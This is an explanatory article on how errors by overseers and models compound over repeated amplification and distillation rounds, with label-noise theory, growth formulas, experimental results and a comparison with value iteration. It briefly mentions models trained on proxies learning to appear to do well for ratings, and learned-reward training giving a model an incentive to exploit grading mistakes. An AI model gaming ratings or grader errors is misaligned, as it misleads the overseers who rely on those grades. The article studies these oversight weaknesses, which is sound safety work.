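# How overseer errors compound across repeated amplification and distillation rounds

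## What is iterated amplification, and what counts as an overseer error?

Iterated amplification is a method for training a machine-learning model to answer questions that no person could answer or check alone. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines their answers into a reply. The developers then train the model to give that reply directly, without the splitting. The cycle then repeats with the improved model and harder questions. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method and tested it on five small algorithmic tasks.

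Iterated amplification addresses a shortage of training signals. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph or judge whether a car drives well. Nobody can judge a plan for a city's transit system this way, because the plan is too large for one reader and its results take years to come in. Developers who rely on a proxy, such as the satisfaction that users report, risk training a model to appear to do well in order to get good ratings. *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (OpenAI, 2018) states the method's two assumptions, that a person who cannot do a whole task can still identify its parts and can do very small instances of it unaided. For example, someone who could not defend a large computer network can still split the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and how the two might interact, and can tell whether a single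 line in a log file looks suspicious.

Iterated amplification has no outside check on its answers. The game-playing program AlphaZero improves by a similar cycle, in which a slow search finds better moves and a network learns to guess them, but there the rules of the game decide who won. In iterated amplification, as Christiano and colleagues explain, what counts as a good answer is only implicit in how the person combines the parts. If a wrong answer gets into the training data, no final score exposes it, and the next model may learn it and pass it on. Christiano listed this danger in *Prize for probable problems* (2018), a post that offered $10,000 for the best evidence that the approach was doomed. He wrote that there might be errors "amplified by amplification" that nobody can easily control. One commenter, eric_langlois, argued that each gain in capability would reduce alignment with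 the overseer, and that larger gains would reduce it more. The argument was informal, and another reader thought it rested partly on a misunderstanding of the scheme. Settling it requires a more exact account of how a mistake passes from one round to the next.

### One round, step by step

The overseer is the person, program or other model that supplies the training signal. Christiano and colleagues write H for the overseer and X for the model in training. Amplify(H, X) is the team of H and several copies of X. To answer a question Q, H asks a copy of X a subquestion, reads the answer, and then picks the next subquestion. After m subquestions, H writes the final answer A. Because H sees each reply before choosing what to ask next, an early reply can affect every later step.

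Training needs far more answers than a person could write this way, so the developers also train a predictor, H′, to stand in for H. Four processes make up the loop:

1. H, with X's help, answers some sampled questions, and the developers record every decision that H makes.
2. H′ learns from these records to predict H's subquestions and final answers.
3. H′, with X's help, answers sampled questions in bulk.
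4. X learns, by ordinary supervised training, to predict those answers from the questions alone.

In the amplification step, the overseer, or its stand-in, combines X's answers into new answers. In the distillation step, X learns to give those new answers directly. In the 2018 experiments, all four processes ran at once, so X's training target kept changing. Dividing the process into "rounds", each with one amplification step and one distillation step, is a simplification, but it is useful for counting mistakes.

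At first, X answers at random and can't help H. H can still answer a few simple questions alone, and X learns to copy those answers. With X answering simple questions, H can answer slightly harder ones, which X then learns too. Hubinger (2020) describes the limit of this process in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. With unlimited data, an unlimited model and unlimited training time, X would match an enormous tree of people who consult one another, which Christiano calls HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". Hubinger adds that people in the tree might follow a bad policy, by accident or on purpose. Perfect training would therefore remove errors of imitation but not the overseer's own errors.

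### A worked example

One of the five tasks concerned permutations. A permutation σ is a rule that shuffles a set of items: it sends each item to exactly one place, and no two items to the same place. Write σ(x) for the place where x lands after one shuffle, and σᵏ(x) for its place after k shuffles. X had to find σᵏ(x) for permutations of up to 64 items and for k up to 63. The overseer could look up any single step σ(x) and always received the right answer. It reduced everything else by halving:

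σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

Suppose that σ sends 1 to 3, 3 to 6, 6 to 2, 2 to 7, and 7 back to 1. To find σ⁴(1), the overseer first asks for σ²(1) and receives 6. It then asks for σ²(6) and receives 7, which it records as the answer. Applying σ to 1 four times also gives 7. The question and its answer go into the training data, and X learns to compute fourth powers directly. Combining two fourth powers then gives an eighth power, combining two eighth powers gives a sixteenth, and five doublings starting from σ reach σ³².

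Now suppose X wrongly answers 2 when the overseer asks for σ²(1). The overseer then asks for σ²(2), X correctly replies 1, and the overseer records σ⁴(1) = 1. This label is wrong even though the overseer followed the procedure exactly. If X learns it, σ⁸(1) also comes out as 1 in the next round, when the true value is 2.

In the experiments, the damage was less direct because the researchers kept drawing new permutations. X could not memorize σ⁴(1) and had to learn a general method for computing such answers. A stray wrong label changes that method only slightly, but a mistake that recurs in the same form across many permutations can become part of it.

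On all five tasks, X learned almost as fast as a model trained on the true answers, and it needed much less input from the overseer. Permutation powering took 7,000 calls to the overseer, whereas supervised training on these tasks took tens of millions of examples. The researchers also tracked accuracy by how many times a question had to be split, which bears on how quickly mistakes build up. However, the experiments provide limited evidence about overseer error. H was a hand-written program that never misread a question or got a lookup wrong, so any mistakes in these runs came from X and H′.

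Developers have since used the components of iterated amplification well beyond toy problems. Anthropic writes in the system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) that the training data included "synthetic data generated by other models", and *SAGE-32B* (2026) describes a model that learned from five million tool-use episodes built with a teacher model. Models also supply grades. In *Rubricon* (2026), one model scored another's answers during training. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a grader trained on the median of several frontier models' scores, to reduce the noise from any one of them.

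### Where a mistake can get in

The overseer may choose the wrong subquestions. For example, an overseer who splits the network job into servers and routers, but forgets to ask how attacks on the two might combine, can get a wrong overall answer even if every subanswer is correct. A better X does not fix this, because the overseer never asks it the missing question.

X may answer a subquestion wrongly, as with σ²(1) above. Some ways of splitting a task let the overseer catch this. To find the distance from x to y in a graph, the overseer in the 2018 experiments asked X for the first vertex on the path and then tested whether that vertex was adjacent to x. If it was not, the overseer returned "?", a special symbol for inconsistent or inconclusive results, instead of a wrong label. The permutation task had no such test, because any of the 64 items looks as plausible as any other.

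The overseer can also combine correct subanswers badly, for instance by forgetting the extra single step when the exponent is odd. In less tidy tasks, much of the judgment lies in combining the subanswers. When a person compares two transit designs, copies of X can estimate the disruption, but the person still has to decide how much disruption a cheaper line is worth.

H′ makes errors of its own. It has to predict how H would respond to X's answers, which change as X improves, so an H′ that matched H early in training later receives answers unlike any it was trained on. Christiano and colleagues therefore kept updating H′ throughout training.

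X may also imitate the amplified system badly, getting a question wrong even though the label is right, perhaps because it saw too few examples. Such an error adds no noise to the current round's labels, but it does harm in the next round, when X supplies subanswers.

For training purposes, an overseer error is a wrong final answer A in a training pair, whether the fault began with H, H′ or a copy of X. These wrong answers are label noise, and the noise rate η is the probability that a label is wrong. The rate does not describe the pattern of the mistakes, which also matters a great deal.

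### Four kinds of label noise

Learning theorists classify label noise by what the chance of a mistake depends on. If an overseer marks lines in a log file as suspicious or harmless, a mistake is a line with the wrong mark.

With symmetric noise, the overseer is equally likely to make a mistake on every line. For example, they press the wrong key once in twenty lines, whatever the line contains. When there are K possible answers, each wrong answer has the same probability, η/(K − 1), where η is the noise rate (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026, *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*). For a permutation of 64 items and a noise rate of 0.1, that is about 0.0016 for each wrong item.

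Class-conditional noise depends only on the true answer. An overseer reluctant to raise false alarms might pass a fifth of the suspicious lines as harmless and flag only a twentieth of the harmless ones. If "suspicious" is the positive answer, then η₊ = 0.20 and η₋ = 0.05. Theorists typically require η₊ + η₋ to stay below 1, because at exactly 1 a harmless line is as likely to be flagged as a suspicious one, and the label carries no information. One of the two rates may still exceed one half. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) shows why this matters in a setting very close to iterated amplification, where an earlier model supplies the labels. That model may be systematically biased on some parts of the domain and mislabel more than half of the examples there.

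In instance-dependent noise, the chance of a mistake varies with the question. The overseer reads most lines correctly but passes every attack that looks like a routine software update, because it does not recognise them as attacks. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) draws the same contrast for crowd workers, between random slips, which are probably easy to fix, and examples that people find hard to classify, which seem harder to fix. One common restriction, Massart noise, keeps the error rate on every question under some bound below one half. The overseer violates this restriction because its error rate on disguised attacks is 1. This error is systematic, so further labels from the same overseer would only repeat it.

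Adversarial noise consists of mistakes that someone chooses in order to do damage. An intruder who has bribed the overseer could have the log lines that record the break-in labeled harmless. A stronger adversary replaces whole examples, both log line and label. Diochnos distinguishes noise, where chance decides which examples the adversary can change, from poisoning, where the adversary chooses which examples to change, up to a limit. The bribery example is closer to poisoning.

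Two datasets with the same noise rate can affect training quite differently. Islam and colleagues degraded images with blur, static and similar corruptions and had a pool of classifiers label them. Co-Teaching and DivideMix, two popular methods for learning from noisy labels, failed on this data in ways they did not at comparable noise levels when the mistakes came from fallible raters.

### The transition matrix

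A transition matrix, T, records class-conditional noise in a table. Each row stands for a true answer, each column for a recorded one, and each entry gives the probability of passing from the one to the other. For the overseer who dislikes false alarms, T looks like this:

| | Recorded as suspicious | Recorded as harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Truly suspicious** | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| **Truly harmless** | 0.05 | 0.95 |

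Each row adds up to 1. Suppose that 100 lines out of 1,000 are suspicious. On average, the overseer flags 80 of them and passes 20, and also flags 45 of the 900 harmless lines. That makes 65 wrong labels, a noise rate of 6.5 per cent. But 45 of the 125 flagged lines, or 36 per cent, are harmless, so a model that learns what "suspicious" means from the flagged lines is learning from much noisier labels than the overall rate implies.

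One table cannot describe instance-dependent noise, so *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (2026) uses a separate matrix T(x) for each question x. For the overseer who cannot recognise disguised attacks, the top row of T(x) would be (0, 1) when the line is a disguised attack and close to (1, 0) for other suspicious lines. An adversary who adapts to earlier examples need not follow any fixed matrix.

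### From one round to the next

Let pₜ be the failure rate in round t, that is, the share of questions that X answers wrongly. Amplification turns pₜ into a noise rate ηₜ among the new labels. Distillation turns ηₜ into the failure rate of the next model:

pₜ → ηₜ → pₜ₊₁

The first arrow depends on m, the number of subquestions per question, and on how the overseer uses the answers. The second depends on whether training averages the mistakes out or copies them. Overseer errors shrink if pₜ₊₁ is smaller than pₜ, persist if the two are equal, and grow if pₜ₊₁ is larger. Modest differences add up over several rounds. If a model starts with a 1 per cent failure rate, multiplying that rate by 1.5 each round brings it above 11 per cent after six rounds, while halving it each round brings it below 0.1 per cent after four.

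The comparison depends on which questions p covers. On any fixed set of hard questions, X starts out guessing, so p falls at first simply because X is learning the task. It is more informative to compare X's failures on fourth powers, once it has learned those, with its failures on eighth powers a round later. The questions must also include the ones the overseer actually asks, because a model could do well on the questions its developers care about but badly on the subquestions those answers depend on. Christiano and colleagues warn that the training questions must cover every subquestion that comes up during amplification, and they chose their own so that each subquestion had a reasonable chance of appearing.

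### What the label-noise model leaves out

The source of mistakes changes between rounds, whereas the simplest results on label noise assume it is fixed. X from one round helps to write the labels for the next, so each round has its own transition matrix, which depends on what X learned in the round before. The mistakes are also unlikely to be independent. All the helpers are copies of one model, and copies that face similar subquestions will tend to fail together, which limits how much a vote among them can help. Christiano and colleagues damped the feedback somewhat by using a running average of X over about 1,000 training batches as the helper, instead of the newest version. Early experiments suggested that this made training more stable.

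A more basic difficulty is that some questions have no single right answer to check a label against. Even among the toy tasks, one question asked for "a vertex on the path" from one point to another, and a path may have several. A model that correctly names a different vertex from the label would be counted as wrong if its answer were simply compared with the label. Islam and colleagues handle ambiguous images by averaging the predictions of many classifiers into a distribution over labels, which helps when the possible answers form a short fixed list. It is less obvious how to handle an open-ended task such as designing a transit system, where two different designs may both be good.

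For questions that depend on value judgments, there may be no standard apart from the overseer. If the target is HCH, a judgment that H makes consistently is part of the target and cannot count as an error, but the same judgment may be a serious systematic error if the target is the truth. The label-noise model defines errors relative to the truth, so it fits permutations and log lines well but policy advice only partly.

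It also treats all wrong answers the same. A cost estimate that is off by 2 per cent counts as just as wrong as one that is off by a factor of ten, although the overseer could build a sound answer on the first and not on the second. And it assumes that X copies answers, whereas Christiano and colleagues suspected that in many important applications developers would learn a reward from the amplified system's judgments and train X to maximise it. The overseer's mistake is then a wrong grade, and training gives X an incentive to find more mistakes like it.

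## How fast do mistakes grow when answers are built from other answers?

Suppose that an overseer needs m subanswers to answer a question, that a single wrong subanswer makes the whole answer wrong, and that the model's mistakes are independent of one another. If the model fails on a share p of questions, each subanswer is right with probability 1 − p, and all m are right with probability (1 − p)ᵐ. The noise rate among the new labels is therefore

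η = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

Suppose also that distillation copies the labels exactly, so that the next model fails at the rate η. Its answers become the subanswers of the following round, and after t rounds the failure rate is

pₜ = 1 − (1 − p₀)^(mᵗ)

The exponent mᵗ is the number of answers from the starting model that one final answer depends on. With ten subquestions per question, that is 10 answers after one round, 100 after two and a million after six. If the starting model fails on 1 per cent of questions, the failure rate is 9.6 per cent after one round and 63 per cent after two. If it fails on only one question in a million, the failure rate still reaches 63 per cent after six rounds.

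| Starting failure rate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | ~100% | ~100% | ~100% | ~100% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | ~100% | ~100% |
| 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

While p is small, η is close to mp, so each round multiplies the failure rate by about m. When m is 10, making the starting model ten times more reliable therefore gains only one extra round. Splitting each question into fewer parts slows the growth per round but not the growth per unit of work. With m = 2, a model that starts at 1 per cent reaches 47 per cent after six rounds, when each answer combines 64 basic parts. Two rounds with m = 10 combine 100 parts. The failure rate depends mainly on the number of basic parts in the finished question, and how the overseer groups them makes little difference.

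Splitting a question more finely may also make each part easier. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) considers this tradeoff for tasks with s steps. A separate call for every step might be more reliable than one long call, but it creates s places to fail instead of one. Splitting reduces the overall error only if p falls by a larger factor than m rises. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) points out that a model working through the whole question in one long chain of reasoning faces a similar risk, because one early mistake can spoil everything after it. Recursion reduces this risk slightly because each subtask returns only its result. Mistakes in its working that do not change the result cannot affect the other subtasks.

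### Errors that the overseer adds

The formula so far assumes a perfect overseer. Let q be the chance that the overseer asks the wrong subquestions or combines correct subanswers badly. The noise rate becomes

η = 1 − (1 − q)(1 − p)ᵐ ≈ q + mp

The overseer works at every level, so q compounds too. Suppose the starting model is perfect, m is 10 and q is 0.1 per cent. The failure rate is then 0.1 per cent after one round, 1.1 per cent after two, 10.5 per cent after three and 67 per cent after four. An answer after four rounds depends on 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 acts of splitting and combining, any of which could go wrong. The model's mistakes in imitating the labels also enter once per level, so q can include them too.

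Some evidence about q comes from systems in which one AI agent delegates work to others. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) fitted a formula of this shape to 1,012 annotated records of such systems, with the number of handoffs between agents in place of m. About one handoff in sixteen went off target. At that rate, a task with ten handoffs would have a 47 per cent chance of at least one going off target. The evidence for the shape of the curve is thin, since only one of the five systems showed a clear rise in failures with the number of handoffs. The rate may also be too high, because a run that goes wrong tends to loop and so records more handoffs.

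### Errors that cancel and errors that coincide

A wrong subanswer does not always make the final answer wrong. In one of the 2018 tasks, the overseer had to find the label attached to the tree containing a vertex x. It asked X for a vertex on the path from x to the labeled vertex, then asked which label belonged to that vertex's tree. If X named a vertex off the path but in the same tree, the overseer still got the right label, because the label applied to the whole tree.

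Permutations offer almost no such protection. A permutation sends each item to a different destination, so if the first half of the calculation gives the wrong item and the second half is correct, the final item must be wrong. It can be right only if the second half also contains a mistake that happens to cancel the first.

Suppose an answer is built from m subanswers, each wrong with probability p, and each wrong subanswer has probability c of spoiling the answer. The answer then fails with probability η = 1 − (1 − cp)ᵐ, or about cmp when p is small. The failure rate stops growing only when cm is 1 or less. With ten subquestions, at least nine in ten wrong subanswers would have to be harmless.

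The accuracy of a combined answer also depends on whether its parts fail on the same questions. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, give the example of ten parts that the model answers with 90 per cent accuracy each. If all ten parts fail on the same tenth of the questions, 90 per cent of the combined answers are right. If each part fails on a different tenth, none are right. If the errors are independent, 35 per cent are right. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) describes both effects when the value-added tax on a transaction is worked out in five steps. Overall accuracy can be higher than the product of the five accuracies when errors cluster on the same hard cases, and lower when errors are spread out or handoffs between steps introduce new ones.

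### The 2018 experiments, level by level

Christiano and colleagues had some early data on how mistakes grow. Besides permutation powering, graph distances and the tree task, X learned to evaluate a variable defined through a chain of up to 64 assignments and to sum a function over all inputs that fit a pattern. Training on each task began with problems of size 8. The size increased whenever X correctly predicted at least 85 per cent of the labels in its dataset, up to a maximum of 64.

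An appendix separates the permutation results by depth, which is the number of times the overseer must halve the power before only single steps remain. Squares and cubes have depth 1, and powers from 32 to 63 have depth 5. The amplified system soon answered squares and cubes perfectly, because it could look up every step without X. At greater depths, its accuracy at depth d + 1 was slightly lower than X's at depth d, because each answer required several correct answers from X. X was always less accurate than the amplified system it imitated, so accuracy dropped twice per level, once in amplification and once in distillation.

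The drops may have been small because each halving needs only two answers from X, so m is 2. If imitation added an error of 0.1 per cent at each depth, X would fail on 0.1 per cent of squares and cubes, 0.3 per cent of questions at depth 2, and about 3 per cent at depth 5. With ten subquestions instead of two, the same imitation error would make most answers at depth 5 wrong.

The levels also trained together, which the formula does not account for. When X improved at squares, the new labels for fourth powers improved immediately, and the researchers discarded each label after about ten uses, so later training could correct an early mistake. A developer who freezes the model after each round and builds the next round on it would lose that protection.

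### Three sources of failure in composed labels

Shin and colleagues studied nearly the same loop in much more detail. They replaced the overseer with a supplied plan that splits each problem and a composition rule that joins the model's answers into a label. The rule is usually a fixed program, though the model can also do the joining. An optional filter removes suspect examples before training, without using the true answers.

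The researchers split the noise rate among accepted labels into two sources. The component error, ε, is the share of labels for which the model got at least one part wrong. The composition error, ξ, is the share that would be wrong even with every part right, so it plays the role of the overseer's own error q. A label can differ from the one that correct parts would have produced only if at least one part is wrong. It follows that

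η ≤ ε + ξ, and ε ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₘ

where εᵢ is the error rate on part i. This bound does not require independent mistakes. If every part has error rate p, then η is at most mp + ξ, so multiplication by m is the worst case for component errors, however they overlap. If the composition rule is always valid and nothing masks a mistake, η equals ε and can be no lower than the error rate of the weakest part.

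The third problem is coverage. The labels may all be correct and still never include the kind of answer that a harder question needs.

A developer could skip splitting the hard questions and train the model on its own direct answers to them. Composed labels are certain to be more accurate than those answers if ε + ξ is smaller than the direct answers' error rate. In the first round of a test on Bash pipelines, which chain simple text-processing commands, 91 per cent of the composed labels were right, compared with 8 per cent of the direct answers.

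Direct self-labelling can work when each new problem is only slightly harder than the last. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) used it to take a small model from 16-digit to 100-digit addition, with the digits written in reverse order. On other tasks they saw an "error avalanche", in which mistakes in the labels for one length produced more mistakes at the next, until training collapsed. When they deliberately added wrong labels, the model tolerated them up to a threshold and failed beyond it. The threshold was higher after 20 rounds than after 5. Shin and colleagues tried Lee's approach on ordinary addition, with a filter that removes answers that are too short. The model gained at most one digit, because the filter doesn't catch wrong sums of the right length.

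**The factor of two.** Accurate labels do not guarantee an equally accurate model. Shin and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new model's failure rate on accepted questions is at most

2η + 2√(ln(2|𝓗|/δ) / 2n) + τ

Here n is the number of independent training examples, 𝓗 is the finite set of models that training can choose from, and τ measures how far training falls short of the best fit to the labels. The set must include a perfect model. With unlimited data and perfect fitting, the error bound falls to 2η. The perfect model disagrees with the labels on a share η of questions, so a model that fits the labels at least as well disagrees with them on at most η. In the worst case, that model repeats every wrong label and also answers wrongly on a share η of questions whose labels were right, so its total error is 2η.

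This guarantee becomes useless after several rounds. With ten parts and no composition error, the ceiling on the failure rate rises twentyfold per round. A failure rate of one in a million could reach 16 per cent after four rounds, and after five the ceiling exceeds 100 per cent. Actual failure rates can be much lower than the ceiling, because training can average out random errors.

**Grid navigation.** A small network had to write a route through a chain of rooms connected by corridors. It first learned single rooms, and each of twelve rounds then added one room, up to thirteen. The researchers built each round's labels by joining the model's routes for the separate rooms. Because the corridors force every route through the same doors, the composition rule is always valid and ξ is zero.

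The researchers ran the same schedule from starting models of different quality. A model that solved 99.4 per cent of single rooms ended with an average accuracy of 80.9 per cent on grids of 2 to 13 rooms. One that started at 79.9 per cent ended at 19.4 per cent. The error rates among their labels also allow a direct check of the growth formula:

| Starting accuracy on one room | Error per room in first labels | Two-room labels wrong: formula | Two-room labels wrong: measured | 13-room labels wrong: formula | 13-room labels wrong: measured |
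|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58.3% | 44.1% | 68.8% | 68.3% | 99.9% | 93.7% |
| 79.9% | 21.4% | 38.2% | 38.1% | 95.6% | 77.1% |
| 95.0% | 5.3% | 10.3% | 10.3% | 50.7% | 32.2% |
| 99.4% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 7.5% | 4.7% |

For two rooms the formula is almost exact, which suggests mistakes in neighbouring rooms were close to independent. For thirteen rooms it predicts too many errors. The formula holds the error per room fixed, but the models trained for eleven more rounds before labelling those grids and probably improved on single rooms.

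In the main run, the share of correct labels for the newest grid size fell from 99.1 per cent in the first round to 93.8 per cent in the twelfth. The decline was mild because each round added only one room. If each round had doubled the number of rooms, there would have been 4,096 rooms after twelve rounds, and at the same error rate per room almost every label would have been wrong.

Distillation did more damage than amplification in this task. Although 93.8 per cent of the 13-room labels were right, the final model solved only 47.0 per cent of 13-room test grids in a single pass. The original one-room model, with each test grid split up for it, averaged 88.6 per cent accuracy over 2 to 13 rooms. The model trained through all twelve rounds could answer without splitting the grid, but averaged 80.9 per cent.

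In the addition task, the composition rule was sometimes wrong because it did not carry between blocks. It cut two long numbers into blocks, added each pair of blocks and wrote the sums side by side. For 1133 + 2244, the block sums are 33 and 77, which correctly give 3377. For 1160 + 2245, they are 33 and 105, which give 33105 instead of 3405. A carry crosses a given block boundary in about half of random sums, and longer numbers have more boundaries, so the rule fails on them more often.

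Without a filter, the share of correct labels fell from 38.0 per cent in the first round to 3.2 per cent in the eighth. Nearly all the errors came from the rule for combining block sums, so a better model could not have fixed them. Among labels for numbers of up to 23 digits, 83.5 per cent were wrong, and 83.3 per cent would have been wrong even with perfect block sums. With a filter that rejected every sum with a carry between blocks, more than 96 per cent of labels were right in every round. Final accuracy on sums of 8 to 23 digits averaged 93.7 per cent with the filter and 33.5 per cent without it.

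The filter removed every example of a carry between blocks, yet the filtered model still learned to handle such carries, perhaps because its training examples included carries inside blocks. On another task, however, filtering left a permanent gap. The model had to find the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string, and the rule took the longer of the runs found in the two halves, so no label could contain a run longer than those the model could already find. The final model was right on 97.6 per cent of ordinary test strings, but its accuracy was near zero when a run across the join was three symbols longer than the longest run in either half. If such cases make up 0.1 per cent of the training examples, a model that always gets them wrong loses only 0.1 percentage points of average accuracy, so a developer who tracks only the average may never notice.

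**Multi-hop questions** are closer to what a human overseer might ask. To answer "In what year did the person who issued the Royal Proclamation of 1763 die?", the model must first name George III and then give 1820. Shin and colleagues used questions with two, three and four such steps, and fine-tuned versions of the language model Qwen3.5 with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters.

In the first round, 45 per cent of the smallest model's composed labels and 65 per cent of the largest model's were right. Longer questions did not make the labels worse. In the third round, when every question had four steps, 70.5 per cent of the largest model's labels were right. Its error rates on those four steps were 13, 25, 28 and 39 per cent under strict scoring. If every step had to be right and errors were independent, 28 per cent of the final answers would have been correct, but 61 per cent were correct under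 the same scoring. One reason is that the model sees the original question and the source passages again at the last step, so it can recover from an earlier mistake. Strict scoring also overstates the errors, because it counts alternative names for a correct answer as wrong. After three rounds, the largest model's accuracy when answering four-step questions directly had risen from 38.3 to 51.5 per cent.

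The growth formula describes the grid labels well but the multi-hop labels badly. In the grid, a wrong turn in any room ruins the route. Multi-hop questions come with documents, so the earlier steps can be partly checked at the final step.

### Comparison with value iteration

Some other algorithms build answers out of their own earlier answers without this kind of error growth. Christiano and colleagues compare iterated amplification to dynamic programming. The most similar algorithm with a well-developed theory of error is value iteration, a method for planning a sequence of actions.

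The value of a state is the total reward the best possible plan would collect from there, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, less than 1, for every step of delay. Value iteration starts with a guess of every state's value, then repeatedly replaces each estimate with the immediate reward of the best action plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. When there are too many states for a table, a trained model has to approximate the estimates, and each iteration adds some error.

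Let Eₖ be the largest error in any state's estimate after k iterations, and let a be the largest error that one iteration can add. An old estimate enters a new one only after multiplication by γ, so Eₖ₊₁ ≤ γEₖ + a. Applying this repeatedly gives the standard bound, which Scherrer and Lesner (2012) prove in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*:

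Eₖ ≤ γᵏE₀ + a(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ)

The accumulated error is at most a/(1 − γ), where a is the error of a single iteration, plus what remains of the starting error, which shrinks toward zero. With γ = 0.9, a/(1 − γ) is ten times the error of a single iteration, however long the process runs. *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (2011) describes the total for a related method as "a decaying average" of the errors made along the way.

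A planner who acts on these estimates can lose more than the error in the estimates. The loss is at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times that error, a result that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits to Singh and Yee (1994). Combining the two bounds gives an eventual loss of at most 2γa/(1 − γ)². *Performance Bounds for Lambda Policy Iteration* (2007) traces the best-known bound for approximate value iteration to a 1996 book by Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, and Scherrer and Lesner construct a case that reaches the bound. Discounting keeps the loss finite, but the bound is 180a when γ is 0.9 and 19,800a when γ is 0.99.

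Amplification follows the same kind of recursion, pₜ₊₁ ≤ mpₜ + q, which gives

pₜ ≤ mᵗp₀ + q(mᵗ − 1)/(m − 1)

This is the value-iteration bound with m in place of γ. Since m is greater than 1, the starting error grows instead of fading, and the total of the errors added later grows too.

The difference comes from how each method uses old answers to produce new ones. When an action could lead to several states, value iteration averages their values, with weights that add up to 1, and then shrinks the result by multiplying it by γ. An overseer who needs ten subanswers cannot average them, so each one counts in full. A developer cannot simply add a discount either. In planning, γ reflects a judgment that later rewards matter less. But in a review of a computer network, a flaw five levels down the tree of questions is as dangerous as one at the top, and a γ of 0.9 would give it only 59 per cent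 of the weight.

The value iteration bound requires a small error at every state, whereas p is an average over questions and can be small even if the model always fails on some of them. Masking can limit error growth in amplification, as discounting does in planning. If a wrong subanswer makes the result wrong with probability c, then cm replaces γ. With ten subquestions and c = 0.05, cm is 0.5, and the failure rate settles at no more than 2q. Some tasks may mask errors this often, but permutation powering and grid navigation do not.

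## Can a trained model be more accurate than its labels?

A trained model can be more accurate than its labels if the mistakes in them are random, because random mistakes have no pattern for the model to learn. When the training data contain many similar questions, the right labels usually outnumber the wrong ones, and a model that treats similar questions alike will follow the majority. Shin and colleagues' upper bound of 2η on the new model's failure rate covers the worst case, in which the model learns every wrong label.

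Suppose an overseer labels 1,000 nearly identical log lines, each recording a burst of failed logins from an unfamiliar address. All are suspicious, but the overseer presses the wrong key a fifth of the time, so about 200 lines get the wrong label. A model trained on these labels that cannot tell the lines apart has to give them all the same answer. "Suspicious" matches the most labels, so the model learns that answer and is right on all 1,000 lines, while the overseer was right on about 800.

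Training here works like a majority vote among the labels of similar questions. At a noise rate of 20 per cent, a vote among 5 labels is wrong 5.8 per cent of the time, among 11 labels 1.2 per cent, and among 21 labels 0.1 per cent. When the labels are noisier, it takes many more of them to average out the errors. At a noise rate of 45 per cent, a vote among 21 labels is still wrong nearly a third of the time.

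### Symmetric noise with two possible answers

Suppose that every question has two possible answers and that each label is wrong with the same probability η, independently of the others. Some log lines are ambiguous, because the same text can come from an attack or from a forgetful employee. Let u(x) be the probability that line x is truly suspicious. The probability that its noisy label reads "suspicious" is then

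ū(x) = (1 − η)u(x) + η(1 − u(x)) = η + (1 − 2η)u(x)

*Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) uses this identity to show when noise is harmless. If η is below one half, ū(x) is above one half exactly when u(x) is. The best possible classifier gives the more likely answer to each question, so it is the same for noisy labels as for clean ones.

Error rates follow the same algebra. Let R be a model's true failure rate and R̄ the rate at which it disagrees with the noisy labels. The model disagrees with a label if it is wrong and the label is right, or if it is right and the label is wrong. Therefore

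R̄ = R(1 − η) + (1 − R)η = η + (1 − 2η)R

Noise raises every model's measured error and squeezes the differences between models, but it leaves their order unchanged. As Diochnos points out, this is true even if none of the available models is perfect. Let R* and R̄* be the two rates for the best available model. Subtracting gives

R − R* = (R̄ − R̄*)/(1 − 2η)

A model's true excess error is its measured excess error divided by 1 − 2η, where η is the label noise rate. At a noise rate of 20 per cent, a perfect model disagrees with 20 per cent of the labels, and a model that gets 5 per cent of questions wrong disagrees with 23 per cent. The measured gap of 3 percentage points corresponds to a true gap of 5. At 45 per cent noise, the same measured gap would correspond to a true gap of 30.

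This also makes it hard to tell when a model has become more accurate than its overseer. The model with a 5 per cent failure rate appears 77 per cent accurate when scored against the overseer's labels, although it is right far more often than the overseer. To see the improvement, developers need some answers from a more reliable source.

### How many labels averaging takes

Angluin and Laird (1988) gave the original result on learning from random mistakes in *Learning From Noisy Examples*. They imagine a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers by searching every traveller. The official sometimes misses contraband, or catches an innocent traveller after someone else has hidden contraband in their luggage. If every example were correct, the official could adopt any rule that agrees with all of them. But one wrong example may rule out the correct rule, so Angluin and Laird had the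 learner choose the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples.

They proved that this works for any noise rate below one half, given enough examples. In the version of the theorem that Diochnos presents, the chosen rule has a true failure rate below f, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of examples n satisfies

n ≥ 2 ln(2|𝓗|/δ) / (f²(1 − 2η)²)

As before, the set of candidate models 𝓗 must contain a perfect one. A model that fails at rate f disagrees with the labels more often than a perfect model does. Without noise, the gap between their disagreement rates is f. Noise shrinks it to (1 − 2η)f, which is where the factor 1 − 2η comes from. The learner needs enough examples to estimate every model's disagreement rate to within half that gap. The factor is squared because halving a gap quadruples the number of examples needed to detect it.

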